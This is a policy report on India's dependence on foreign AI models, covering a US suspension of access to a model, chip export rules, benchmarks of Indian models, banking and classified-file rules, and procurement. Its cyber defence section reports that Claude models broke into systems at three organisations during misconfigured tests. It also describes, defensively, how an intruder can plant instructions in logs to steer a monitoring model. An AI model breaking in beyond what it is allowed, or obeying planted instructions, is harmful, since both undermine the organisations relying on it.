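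The US government acted after Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department may reimpose the controls.

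Gupta wrote a few days later that the US government had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5, which conflicts with Sobhan's account. Perhaps the legal control had ended but the model was still available only to a small group of partners, in which case an Indian agency outside that group still could not use it.

American customers lost the models too, so the order did not single out India. Hosting a model in India would not have solved the problem, because the order depended on the user's nationality, not the server's location. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can also apply to internal tools and automated agents that send requests to a restricted model. If an Indian bank had built Fable 5 into its fraud checks, those checks would have failed or fallen back on something weaker.

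Customers could at least fall back on Anthropic's other models, which kept running. Some left altogether. Lindy, an AI startup, moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. A bank or a ministry would find switching models harder, since it would have to test the new model, retrain staff and perhaps obtain regulatory approval again.

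The shutdown revived an old argument in India. Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani had wanted India to become the world's capital of AI applications, while Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned of "technological colonisation". According to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), the American order lent weight to Raghavan's warning. The government asked its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps in India's AI self-reliance. Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the think tank's advice could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission or a new programme.

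On 16 November, Sarvam itself began selling access to foreign models through Token Factory, a service that runs eight models on Indian infrastructure. According to Bordoloi's *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (2026), six are Chinese and one is Sarvam's own. The next day, Raghavan warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Critics objected that public money was subsidising GPUs that would mostly run Chinese models. Bordoloi defends the service as a way to pay for Sarvam's research.

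Sarvam holds copies of Qwen's open weights, so Alibaba cannot switch off the model on Sarvam's servers the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. But Sarvam's customers do depend on Alibaba for the next version of Qwen, and that dependence grows over the years.

### What would stop, and when

An offline model relies on foreign suppliers for several things, and some would fail much sooner than others if the suppliers withdrew. The table assumes that the United States or an American company ended all cooperation with an Indian developer and its customers.

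| Layer | Who could cut it off | Stops at once | In trouble within a year | Keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | US government, Nvidia, Google | New deliveries | Repairs, training of larger models | Chips already in India |
| Training cloud | Google, for Dhīr | Training on rented chips | New versions, unless the developer moves | Models already released |
| Software | Nvidia, American download sites | Downloads and technical support | Security fixes, support for new chips | Saved copies without expiring licences |
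| Weights | Nobody, for a saved open model | Closed models in a foreign cloud | New foreign versions | The saved file |
| Staff | Foreign employers, by hiring them | Help from foreign engineers | Retraining, if key people leave | Daily use |

A ministry that runs a model but does not train one is well protected against a cutoff in foreign chip supplies. In the earlier example, 200 officers used about 1 per cent of one chip, so a few spares might last the ministry for years.

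Training needs far more chips. EKA-1 was trained on 896 of them for about 37 days. The IndiaAI Mission has over 40 times as many, 38,000 GPUs, so India could go on training models of EKA-1's size even if no more chips arrived. A model with ten times as many active parameters and three times as much training text would need about 30 times the computing. That would occupy all 38,000 chips for about 26 days, if they were as fast as Soket's and nobody else needed them. A ban on new chips would therefore most hinder the training of the larger models that India hopes will help it catch up.

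ZenteiQ relies more on a foreign cloud for training than Sarvam does. It trained Dhīr on Google's chips (TPUs) in Google's cloud. If Google closed the account, ZenteiQ would have to stop training that day and adapt its software to other chips, though copies of Dhīr already on people's phones would keep working. Sarvam used the IndiaAI Mission's GPUs, with data-centre support from Yotta, an Indian company, and technical support from Nvidia, according to CIOL. A hostile order could end Nvidia's help and deliveries, but stopping machines that an Indian company operates would be much harder.

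Most of the software is open source, so a foreign supplier cannot withdraw a saved copy. Nvidia's drivers are not fully open, but an installed driver normally keeps working after support ends, though it no longer receives security fixes. An air gap makes late fixes less dangerous. A new generation of chips would still need new drivers. A ministry should check every commercial program in the system for a licence that expires or requires contact with a server.

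Keeping engineers is harder than keeping copies of software. In a team as small as Soket's, losing two or three engineers could delay a repair or a new version more than a late shipment of chips would. No foreign government can order Indian engineers in Bengaluru to stop work, but foreign companies can offer them better pay. Indian engineers at American companies face a different risk, since the June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's own models.

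### Export rules and Indian chips

India can currently buy American AI chips more freely than several of its neighbours, but the rules have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide. It placed India in a middle group of countries with limits on how many chips they could import. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Quartz (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in early 2026 that the US government had still not formally rescinded it.

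A new rule followed on 16 November 2026, requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on to countries of concern (webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips*, 2026). India is not on that list. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes. The rule took effect on 19 November.

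An Indian company that buys chips for a data centre in Mumbai therefore faces no new licence requirement from the list of five countries. One that plans to rent computing power in Singapore or Malaysia could still have trouble, because its provider may get fewer chips. The policy may well change again. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) described an administration divided over how to regulate these sales.

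Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should not accept "discretionary access" to American AI. He wanted the US to treat India as an ally, or at least to set clear rules based on agreements such as Pax Silica, an American-led pact on technology supply chains. Clear rules would help with chips as much as with models, although a future administration could break them.

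India cannot yet make a substitute. Tata Electronics' factory project at Dholera, in Gujarat, uses technology from the Taiwanese company Powerchip and is designed for circuits of 28 nanometres and larger. That suits cars and appliances, but it is several generations behind the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's H100. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said in early 2025 that India would have its own GPU within three to five years. Even if Indian engineers design one by then, they will probably need a foreign factory to make it.

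### Four ways to get a model

A ministry worried about depending on foreign suppliers can choose an Indian open-weight model, a foreign open-weight model run offline, an American company's airgapped product, or a foreign company's cloud service with servers in India.

| | Indian open weights | Foreign open weights, offline | American airgapped product | Foreign cloud in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
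| Who can stop it | Nobody, once installed | Nobody, once installed | Supplier or US government can end updates and renewals | Supplier or US government, at once |
| Who can inspect it | Buyer; training records too, if the developer agrees | Buyer, but seldom the training data | Mainly the supplier | Mainly the supplier |
| Capability | Lower, from a narrow choice | Wide choice, some close to the frontier | Strong closed models | Strong closed models, except those held back |
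| Cost | Hardware and staff | Hardware and staff; more hardware for the largest models | Hardware, staff and licence | Payment for use |

An Indian model makes most sense for an agency that expects to need changes for many years. A ministry can enforce a contract with Soket in Indian courts, Soket's engineers can apply for Indian security clearance, and a ministry is a large enough customer for the company to care about faults in the model's Odia. A foreign developer has little reason to send people to an airgapped site in Delhi. However, Soket may not last. It was reported to have no paying customers yet, and if it failed, the ministry would have the weights but need to find someone else to maintain them.

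Foreign open-weight models offer more capability today. Token Factory's list includes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3, and a ministry with enough memory could install any of them behind an air gap. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the consultancy AI&Beyond, told Gupta that such models are much cheaper to run on domestic infrastructure and that users can adapt them fully. He added that Washington might read wide use of Chinese models as a political signal. A buyer who fears hidden behaviour in Chinese weights can use an American model such as Meta's Muse Spark Open instead. A developer cannot recall weights it has already released, even if it keeps its next model closed, so these models protect a ministry from a sudden cut-off as well as EKA-1 does.

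Google Distributed Cloud is the best-known American airgapped product. Its airgapped version runs Google's cloud software and Gemini models on servers in the customer's building, with no connection to Google. It suits an office that wants a strong closed model but lacks the engineers to assemble a system, since one supplier is responsible for everything. The American government has cleared the product for secret and top-secret work, which is some evidence that the isolation is sound. But Google keeps control of the weights, and the American government could forbid it to supply the next version. An order like the one in June could also make it unlawful for Google to let Indian officers use the installed copy, although Google could not stop them remotely. Before signing, a ministry should get a written promise that the model will keep running without a new licence key after the contract ends,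 and then test this by moving the machine's clock forward.

The fourth option became more attractive in August 2026, when Anthropic began processing Claude requests in India through Amazon's cloud. The service covers Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, according to Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India*. *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) linked the move to growing demand from Indian organisations. The customer gets a strong model without having to buy or patch a machine, and pays nothing when the model is idle. Running a dedicated server for the 200 officers in the earlier example would cost about $35 per million tokens written. A cloud service that charged less than that, including the cost of reading their documents, would be cheaper even before counting the technicians' pay. The Claude service is unsuitable for secrets because it is online and the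 supplier is subject to American courts.

These options can be combined. An office with routine work could use the Indian cloud region every day and keep an open-weight model, tested on the office's own questions, on a server in the building in case the service stops. That would have covered the June shutdown at little cost. The fallback could be EKA-1 or a foreign model, whichever did better in the tests. Supply risk is a reason to prefer the Indian model only over a longer period, because India would need people who have trained a model themselves if foreign developers stopped publishing their weights.

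### What the United States and France chose

The American government mostly buys closed models from American companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But Anthropic refused to supply Claude without the limits that prevent its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic is contesting the label in court.

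So a government can have this problem with a supplier from its own country, and a model's licence matters more here than its developer's nationality. Anthropic could refuse because it controlled the weights. Once the Indian armed forces had downloaded EKA-1, Soket could not impose such limits on them, because the model's Apache licence allows any use.

France chose a domestic developer, Mistral AI of Paris. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets it run Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. Sobhan reported that, after the June shutdown, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over American models a "kill switch". France's agreement protects its forces from that power, but they still depend on American hardware because Mistral, like Soket and Sarvam, trains its models on Nvidia chips.

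## What the Indian models can and cannot do

Soket's published test scores put EKA-1 slightly below the middle of a group of eight open-weight models of similar size. The launch reports include no scores for Dhīr or for Chariot-1's language model, though ZenteiQ has stated some of Dhīr's limits. There is therefore little evidence of what these models can do, and most of it comes from the companies that made them.

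### EKA-1's scores

Soket AI compared EKA-1 with seven other models on 11 tests. The table covers nine of the tests and three of the other models: Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Scores are percentages, and ranks are out of all eight models.

| Test | What the model has to do | EKA-1 | Sarvam-30B | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.8 | EKA-1's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
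| MMLU-Redux | Answer academic questions in English | 80.5 | 69.9 | 89.4 | 91.9 | 5th |
| MILU | Answer exam questions in Indian languages | 49.9 | 48.3 | 69.6 | 57.4 | 4th |
| XQuAD-IN | Answer questions about a passage in Indian languages | 86.0 | 62.6 | 89.7 | 80.2 | 4th |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage in English | 82.7 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 86.8 | 6th |
| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check | 72.6 | 77.1 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 8th |
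| HumanEval+ | Write short Python functions | 89.6 | 78.0 | 33.5 | 82.9 | 1st |
| MBPP+ | Write short Python programs | 75.1 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 81.7 | 8th |
| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic problems | 92.0 | 93.8 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 7th |
| MATH-500 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 92.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 7th |

Soket AI highlights that EKA-1 came first on HumanEval and its stricter version, HumanEval+. But EKA-1 came last on MBPP+, which tests much the same skill. Gemma had the best score on MBPP+ and the worst on HumanEval+. A model that leads on one set of simple Python exercises should not fail two thirds of another, so Gemma most likely wrapped its HumanEval answers in explanations or formatting that the grading program could not run. If so, EKA-1's lead over Gemma on HumanEval is weak evidence that it writes better code. On the basic HumanEval, EKA-1 solved 7 more of the 164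 problems than the second-placed model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a gap that chance could produce.

The Indian-language results are the most awkward for anyone who wants to buy an Indian model for its languages. MILU's questions have four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25. After allowing for lucky guesses, EKA-1 knew roughly a third of the answers and Gemma about 60 per cent. The best model, Muse-Glimmer, scored 72.6, and it is foreign too. On XQuAD-IN, where the passage contains the answer, EKA-1 was only four points behind the leader. (Another AI model graded those answers, which adds some error.)

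EKA-1 may improve with reinforcement learning, which most of its rivals have had and it has not. That training often helps with mathematics and with following instructions, two of EKA-1's weak areas. It is less likely to help with MILU, since a model learns most of its facts in pretraining.

Sarvam AI's AIKosh page for its model, *sarvam-30B* (2026), claims "state-of-the-art performance across 22 Indian languages for its model size". In Soket's tests, Sarvam-30B came seventh on MILU and last on XQuAD-IN. These results are weak evidence that the claim was false when Sarvam made it, because Soket is a competitor and several of the other models it tested are newer. A ministry choosing between Sarvam-30B and Soket's EKA-1 should test both on its own files. Few outsiders seem to have started testing EKA-1. In early December, AIKosh showed 3,745 views of the model and no downloads, although it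 was also available on Hugging Face.

### Dhīr's stated limits

With Dhīr's technical report still to come in early November, ZenteiQ's product page was the best guide to the models' limits. According to Makhana Mornings, ZenteiQ used only English to test how well they follow instructions. The models also accept only text, recall facts poorly without a source, and need a person to review anything consequential.

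These limits matter most where Dhīr is meant to be useful. A health worker with the model on her phone cannot photograph a form and ask about it, or speak a question, unless another program first turns the image or sound into text. No published test measures how often the model follows a request in Telugu for a three-sentence answer. Without the relevant manual on the phone, she should not trust a dose or legal deadline from the model, because two billion parameters leave little room for facts.

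There is more evidence of what some foreign models of this size can do. eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* reports that the Chinese model, which has 2 billion parameters, scored 15 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best result at its release for any open-weight model below 4 billion parameters. Its developer reported a score of 46.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real faults in published software, but only 14.4 per cent on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

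However, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B* lists only English and Chinese as the model's languages. For a Marathi speaker with a phone and no signal, Dhīr could be the better choice even if it is the weaker model overall. According to Webindia123, ZenteiQ said it would publish its evaluation tools on AIKosh. Once they are out, a state government could use them to check this.

### Chariot-1's tokeniser

Chariot's main published result, which IANS reported, is that IndicShift uses up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's tokeniser.

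Most tokenisers start from single characters or bytes and give any sequence common in the training text its own token. English dominates that text, so a common English word becomes one token while a Hindi or Tamil word breaks into several. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (Brahma, Karthika and colleagues) covers 17 Indian languages in 11 scripts and concludes that existing tokenisers often favour languages with plenty of text. IndicShift reduces the problem by mapping equivalent letters from different scripts to one shared alphabet, so the Hindi and Bengali letters for "ka" become the same letter. A word common to both languages can then share a token, and languages with little text benefit from those with more.

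A model writes one token at a time, so it finishes an answer sooner when the answer takes fewer tokens. On the laptop in the earlier example, the largest Chariot-1 model could write at most 50 tokens a second. At that speed, a Hindi answer of 500 tokens would take 10 seconds, and the same answer in 1,250 tokens would take 25. A model could also take in up to 2.5 times as much Hindi text at once. A cloud service that charged by the token would cost up to 60 per cent less, but a ministry with its own mostly idle server would save almost nothing.

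These "up to" figures are best cases. OpenAI's older tokenisers split Indian text into far more pieces than its newer ones, and IANS does not say which version was used in the comparison. An offline buyer would be choosing among open models, so OpenAI's tokeniser is also the wrong baseline. EKA-1's 69 per cent saving over Qwen3's tokeniser means about 3.2 times fewer tokens, but this doesn't show that its tokeniser is better than Chariot's, because the two companies measured against different tokenisers. A buyer could compare the two directly in an afternoon by running both on the same thousand pages.

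Chariot also reports that IndicShift improves performance on Indian languages by 5 to 8 per cent for the same amount of computing, without loss in English or code. The launch coverage does not name the tests, and it is unclear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. A score of 50 could therefore rise to about 53 or to about 56.

Some of Chariot-1's weights may now be public. AIKosh lists the language model with a 1.10 GB file, which two people had downloaded by early December. The file is too small for the 10.7-billion-parameter version, which needs about 5.4 GB even at four bits per weight, but it could hold the 1.7-billion-parameter version at about five bits per weight.

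Chariot's strongest claim is about speech recognition. According to a company press release in Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026), its real-time transcription model was more accurate in ten Indian languages than every rival tested. Some rivals processed the whole recording before transcribing it, which should have helped them because later words help to identify earlier ones. If an outside test confirmed the result, the model could be more useful to police or the armed forces than another chatbot, but they would need its weights to run it on an isolated network.

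### Larger models, in India and abroad

Gnani.ai, another Indian company, makes a model very similar to EKA-1. *Evon v3.3* has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and covers ten Indian languages and English, according to *gnani-evon-v3.3* (2026). It accepts up to 128K tokens at once, twice EKA-1's limit. Gnani describes "best-in-class Indic capability" as the objective of the release, not as a test result. It also says it used continued pretraining, so it started from an existing model. That model is probably Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has the same size and hybrid design. A ministry that wants a model trained in India from the start should ask Gnani which base it used.

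Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters, 10.3 billion of them active, and needs about 53 GB of memory at four bits, so it still fits on one 80 GB graphics processor. Business Today (2026) reported Sarvam's claim that the model performs on par with frontier systems of comparable size, including closed ones. The comparison with closed models is hard to check because developers seldom publish their sizes. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's announcement, the model was competitive with DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini in Sarvam's tests. Those models came out in January and April 2025, so by this account India's strongest open model was about a year behind the leaders when Sarvam released it in early 2026.

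The strongest open-weight models are much larger. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained its newest model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. That is roughly seven times as many chip-days as EKA-1's final run, on faster chips. At four bits each, the model's trillion parameters would need 500 GB of memory, or at least seven 80 GB processors. Mistral considers it the best open model for cybersecurity, finance and law, almost the same fields Soket has chosen.

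None of the tests above shows clearly how far EKA-1 is behind frontier models. Soket's comparison includes no closed model, and most of the eight models score above 90 on school arithmetic and competition mathematics, so a far better model could gain only a few points. The gap appears in long tasks, where one early mistake can ruin the steps that follow, but Soket has not yet published results for such tasks.

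EKA-1's size explains only part of the gap. Inkling-2-Mini, whose text part is almost exactly as large, scored 79 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line test mentioned earlier. A small model can therefore do demanding work if its developer trains it well for that work.

### Translation, files and drafting

Translation suits a small offline model because the original text supplies the facts, and an officer who reads both languages can check the result. None of Soket's 11 tests measures translation, so a ministry might do better with a model built for it. AIKosh lists a Sarvam model that translates 22 Indian languages. Featherless' *en-indic-translate-26b* (2026) describes another option, a version of Gemma trained further to translate English scientific documents into 11 Indian languages while preserving formulas and layout. It translates only from English, so it would not help an office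 that receives petitions in Odia and replies in English.

Featherless sells online access to that model for $0.80 per million tokens written. The isolated server for 200 officers in the earlier example cost about $35 for the same amount. Translating a text offline therefore costs over 40 times as much, so a ministry should first be sure that the text is sensitive.

Petitions also arrive in Hindi or Tamil typed in Latin letters, the way people write on their phones. To prepare for this, Nvidia included 225 billion tokens of romanised text in the data it made for Indian languages, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. A ministry's test set should contain such messages, because a model that reads Devanagari well may misread "kripya mera avedan dekhein" ("please look at my application").

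The strongest evidence for EKA-1 is in searching files and answering from them, but it still got 14 per cent of the XQuAD-IN questions wrong when given the passage containing the answer. At that rate, if the search software finds the right passage 90 per cent of the time, officers would get a sound answer to about 77 per cent of their questions. On BoolQ, which tests yes-or-no questions, EKA-1 scored 82.7. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 62, so EKA-1 is only about halfway from there to a perfect score. Officers ask many yes-or-no questions, such as whether an order permits a certain expense, and they should read the cited paragraph before they act on the answer.

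Scanned files require another tool. MWire Labs offers NE-OCR, which recognises printed text in north-eastern languages, including Assamese, Bodo, Khasi and Mizo, and is also on AIKosh. Offices in that region could use it to extract text from scans for a text-only model, if the model knows the language.

No published test covers EKA-1's summaries. Summarising is harder than it looks because readers can spot false statements but not omissions. Summaries are safest when the officer already knows the file and wants a reminder, and riskiest when the officer reads the summary instead of the file.

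Drafting letters is a good use for a small model because someone will edit the draft anyway, but an officer using EKA-1 would have to edit quite a lot. IFEval prompts contain instructions such as a minimum length or a ban on commas, and a model passes a prompt only if it obeys every instruction in it. EKA-1 failed 27 per cent of the prompts, five times as many as Gemma. An officer who asked it for 200 words with no names might often have to repeat the request.

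### Code, fraud and intelligence

EKA-1 can probably write short functions and database queries well enough to help programmers on an isolated network, who cannot use online assistants. Repairing a large program is harder, because it requires finding the fault among thousands of files and changing several of them without breaking anything else. LabIndex lists a developer-reported score of 69.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for Laguna XS2, an open-weight model with 33 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Soket has not published a comparable score for EKA-1, so teams that want help with large repairs currently have better-documented choices on similar hardware.

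In fraud review, a language model should check payments that an ordinary statistical program has already flagged. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent. A statistical program that catches 95 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest payments would flag 95 frauds and about 10,000 honest payments, too many for investigators to read. A language model could read each flagged payment with the customer's messages and past complaints. If it dismissed 90 per cent of the honest payments and 5 per cent of the frauds, about 1,000 honest payments and 90 frauds would remain. Investigators would have about 90 per cent fewer cases to read, but would miss about five more frauds.

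These rates are invented, and no published test shows what EKA-1's would be. But the task suits an offline model because it consists of many short, similar judgements on data that a bank does not want to send out, and the bank has years of settled cases it can use to train the model further and then test it.

Intelligence analysis is the task least suited to a small model, although the material is so secret that an air gap is almost unavoidable. An analyst has to judge whether a source is lying, notice what is missing and weigh conflicting reports. This takes broad knowledge, and nobody can quickly check the conclusion. EKA-1's MILU score suggests it may do this poorly. It could still help with clerical work, such as translating intercepted messages, listing every mention of a ship or finding earlier reports about the same unit. For the analysis itself, an agency that must stay offline has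 good reason to pay for the hardware that a much larger open-weight model needs.

### Cyber defence

The strongest AI models can already break into real computer systems, as Claude models did at three organisations during the misconfigured security tests described earlier. Such attacks could become common if they are cheap. If each attempt cost $200 in computing, for example, an attacker could try a thousand organisations for $200,000, and most of them could not afford a team of experts to look for the same weaknesses first.

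EKA-1 would almost certainly lose a direct contest with such a model. Its best coding scores come from exercises of a few lines, which are very different from finding an unknown flaw in a large program. Defenders need the strongest model they can get for that work, which is why CERT-In spent months seeking access to Mythos.

Soket's case for EKA-1 is that it is specialised. In a launch statement quoted by IANS, Upperwal called the model "specifically tailored" to its target sectors, which include cybersecurity, and Krishnan also listed cybersecurity among the models' uses. The argument has some force because a defender has private data that the attacker lacks at first, including years of logs, a map of the network and a record of what each machine normally does. Many organisations will not send that data to a foreign cloud. A modest model with access to it could notice that a payroll server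 had connected to a design office for the first time, which a stronger model without the logs could not.

Even a weak detector can be valuable, because an attacker usually has to take many steps. If an intrusion takes 100 steps and the model has a 2 per cent chance of detecting each one, the chance that it detects at least one is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). With a 0.5 per cent chance per step, it is 39 per cent. The real chances would be lower, since an attacker who has found a quiet method will keep using it.

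False alarms are the main drawback. On a network that records 100,000 routine events a day, a model that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise 100 false alarms. Analysts would need nearly 17 hours to check them at ten minutes each. Staff who face that every day soon stop reading alarms, including real ones.

An intruder can also plant instructions to the model in the logs it reads, for example by choosing a file name or username that contains an instruction to ignore later entries. Soket has published no results on how well EKA-1 resists such instructions, so the model should be able to raise alarms but not close them.

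An organisation can test a defensive model before relying on it by running it on logs of past attacks mixed with logs from ordinary days, then counting the attacks it finds and its false alarms. None of Soket's 11 published tests measures anything like this, so for now "tailored" describes the company's intention more than a proven ability.

The argument from private data also applies to every open-weight model. A bank could train Gemma or Qwen on the same logs, on similar hardware, and would start from a model that did better on most of Soket's own tests. A national agency could afford the processors for Mistral Large 4. Franzen reported that Mistral planned to give cybersecurity leaders and government authorities about three weeks with that model before releasing the weights, so that some defenders would have it before attackers could download it. Soket could best answer this by showing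 that EKA-1 finds attacks on Indian banks that these models miss.

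## How civilian ministries and banks would adopt them

Indian rules require isolation from the internet only for classified government files. Payment data must be stored in India, and most other official and bank data is subject to neither requirement. A ministry or bank that air-gaps EKA-1 is therefore often doing more than the rules require, and it needs its own reason to pay for the extra work.

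### Rules for government files

The Ministry of Home Affairs' 2014 *National Information Security Policy and Guidelines* sorts government information into five classes. Disclosing a top secret file could do exceptionally grave damage to the country, and disclosing a secret file could do serious damage. Disclosing a confidential file could harm the organisation that holds it. Restricted files are for official use only, and unclassified files need no protection. Staff must protect unlabelled files at least as well as restricted ones.

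The guidelines explicitly ban an internet connection only for systems that hold top secret files. A ministry must keep other classified files in a separate network zone from the one where staff browse the web and read outside email, with physical separation wherever possible. It may put classified data in a cloud if it encrypts the data in storage and in transit, but this helps little with a language model, which needs unencrypted text.

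Later instructions are stricter. In December 2022 the Home Ministry told central and state officials to do classified work only on a standalone computer with no internet connection, according to ETV Bharat. MediaNews4U reported that the Information and Broadcasting Ministry has barred its staff from sharing top secret or secret documents over the internet, after many officials had shared them on WhatsApp and Telegram.

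Read literally, the 2022 instruction would rule out a shared EKA-1 server even if it had no internet connection, because a server that 200 officers reach over an internal network is not a standalone computer. A copy of Dhīr on one isolated desktop would comply. The Home Ministry's guidelines describe how to protect classified networks, so a security officer would probably accept an isolated server, but a ministry should get that interpretation in writing before it buys one.

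In January 2025 the Finance Ministry told its staff to avoid AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers and devices, because of the risk to confidential documents. The instruction did not distinguish between DeepSeek's app, which sends questions to a company's servers, and DeepSeek's weights, which a ministry can run on its own computers. An airgapped EKA-1 poses no risk of sending documents to a developer, but it is still an AI tool on an office computer, so the ministry would have to amend or clarify the instruction before its staff could safely use it.

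The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers digital information about identifiable people, whatever its security classification. It does not require an air gap, and it allows personal data to leave India unless the central government restricts the transfer. Organisations must take reasonable security measures, or face fines of up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion), and must report breaches. Most of these duties begin in May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025.

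The Act treats the state more leniently than companies. The central government can exempt a whole agency on grounds such as national security or public order. Other state bodies can often process personal data without fresh consent when they provide a benefit, certificate or licence, and they do not have to erase data on request. A bank has no such exemption from erasure. If it trains EKA-1 on customers' files and a customer later becomes entitled to have a file erased, the bank can delete the file from its records and search index but cannot remove it from the model's weights. Retrieval is therefore safer than training on customer data, unless the bank removes the personal details first.

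### Rules for banks

Since 2018, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has required banks and payment companies to store full payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but they must then delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. Pasting payment records into a foreign chatbot that kept its logs for a month would break that rule. A connected server in Mumbai would comply, whether it ran EKA-1 or an American model, as long as its logs and backups also stayed in India.

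Under the Reserve Bank of India's outsourcing rules, a bank that hires a company to run a service remains responsible for it, and the contract must let both the bank and the regulator inspect the work. The Reserve Bank's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), by a committee of academics, officials and executives that it appointed, explains how these rules apply to AI. They cover a bank that hires a company to deliver a service using AI, and the committee found that existing contracts did not explicitly cover the risks of AI. A bank that uses another company's model in its own operations is not outsourcing, so its ordinary internal controls apply.

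The same copy of EKA-1 could fall under different rules depending on who runs it. A bank that installs the weights itself avoids the outsourcing rules but has to do all the work alone.

| Rule or report | Air gap | Storage in India |
|---|---|---|
| Home Ministry guidelines | No internet connection for top secret systems | No general rule, but isolation has that effect |
| Home Ministry instruction, December 2022 | Standalone computer for all classified work | Same effect |
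| Finance Ministry instruction, January 2025 | No; staff should avoid AI tools altogether | No |
| Data protection Act, 2023 | No | No, unless the government restricts a transfer |
| Reserve Bank payment-data rule, 2018 | No | Yes |
| Reserve Bank outsourcing rules | No | Not in themselves; the payment-data rule still applies |
| FREE-AI report, 2025 | No | No; its recommendations do not bind banks |

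None of these rules requires an Indian model. The FREE-AI committee came closest when it recommended that regulators and industry develop Indian models for finance and offer them as a public good. It argued that general models do not reflect Indian regulations, products and languages, and that Indian ones would give the sector control over how models behave and are retrained. EKA-1 is Indian but does not yet fit that description, because it is a general model that its developer hopes to specialise.

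### Classifying the files and choosing a model

Suppose the 200 officers in the earlier example work in a civilian ministry that wants to search its own orders and draft replies to letters. The divisions that created the files must first check the files' security labels. The ministry's chief information security officer oversees the work and reports directly to the Secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, not to the head of IT. That matters because the head of IT may want the new system most.

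Loading every file at once would be a mistake, because if the index includes ten top secret files, a ministry has to protect the whole server as a top secret system. The Home Ministry expects most information to need no label above confidential, so a ministry could keep its few top secret files on paper or on a separate computer. If its officers' ordinary work turns out to involve only restricted and unclassified files, a connected server in an Indian data centre may be enough.

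The head of IT and some of the officers then shortlist models from AIKosh. MeitY runs the catalogue, but a listing is not a security approval, and the adopting ministry remains responsible for its choice. The shortlist should include at least one foreign open-weight model for comparison, since EKA-1 came fourth of eight on both Indian-language tests in Soket's own results.

### Buying the server and the support

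A ministry can download EKA-1 without making a purchase, but it needs to buy a server and a support contract, either together or separately. Its financial adviser checks the purchase against the General Financial Rules, the finance ministry's rulebook for public spending. The rules require ministries to use the Government e-Marketplace, an official online shop and bidding site, for goods and services available there. Larger purchases go to competitive bidding.

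The government's Make in India order, first issued in 2017, gives preference to bidders whose products have at least 50 per cent Indian content, known as Class I local suppliers. Class II suppliers, with 20 to 50 per cent, can bid but get no preference. Bidders below 20 per cent normally cannot take part in domestic tenders, although the ministry responsible for a product can set different thresholds.

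An AI server scores low under this formula because its most expensive part, the graphics processor, is imported. If a server costs ₹60 lakh (₹6 million) and ₹45 lakh of that pays for imported parts, its local content is 25 per cent, so it is Class II. If the imported parts cost ₹50 lakh, local content is 17 per cent and the supplier could not normally bid. The Indian model running on the server does not change the percentage, because the ministry downloaded it for free.

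The preference is more likely to help Soket when it bids for support contracts. Suppose a Class II company offers to maintain the system for ₹40 lakh a year and Soket, as a Class I supplier, asks for ₹46 lakh. Soket's bid is within 20 per cent of the lowest, so it may take the contract, but only if it agrees to do the work for ₹40 lakh. A small company with a large research bill may not find the contract worth taking at that price.

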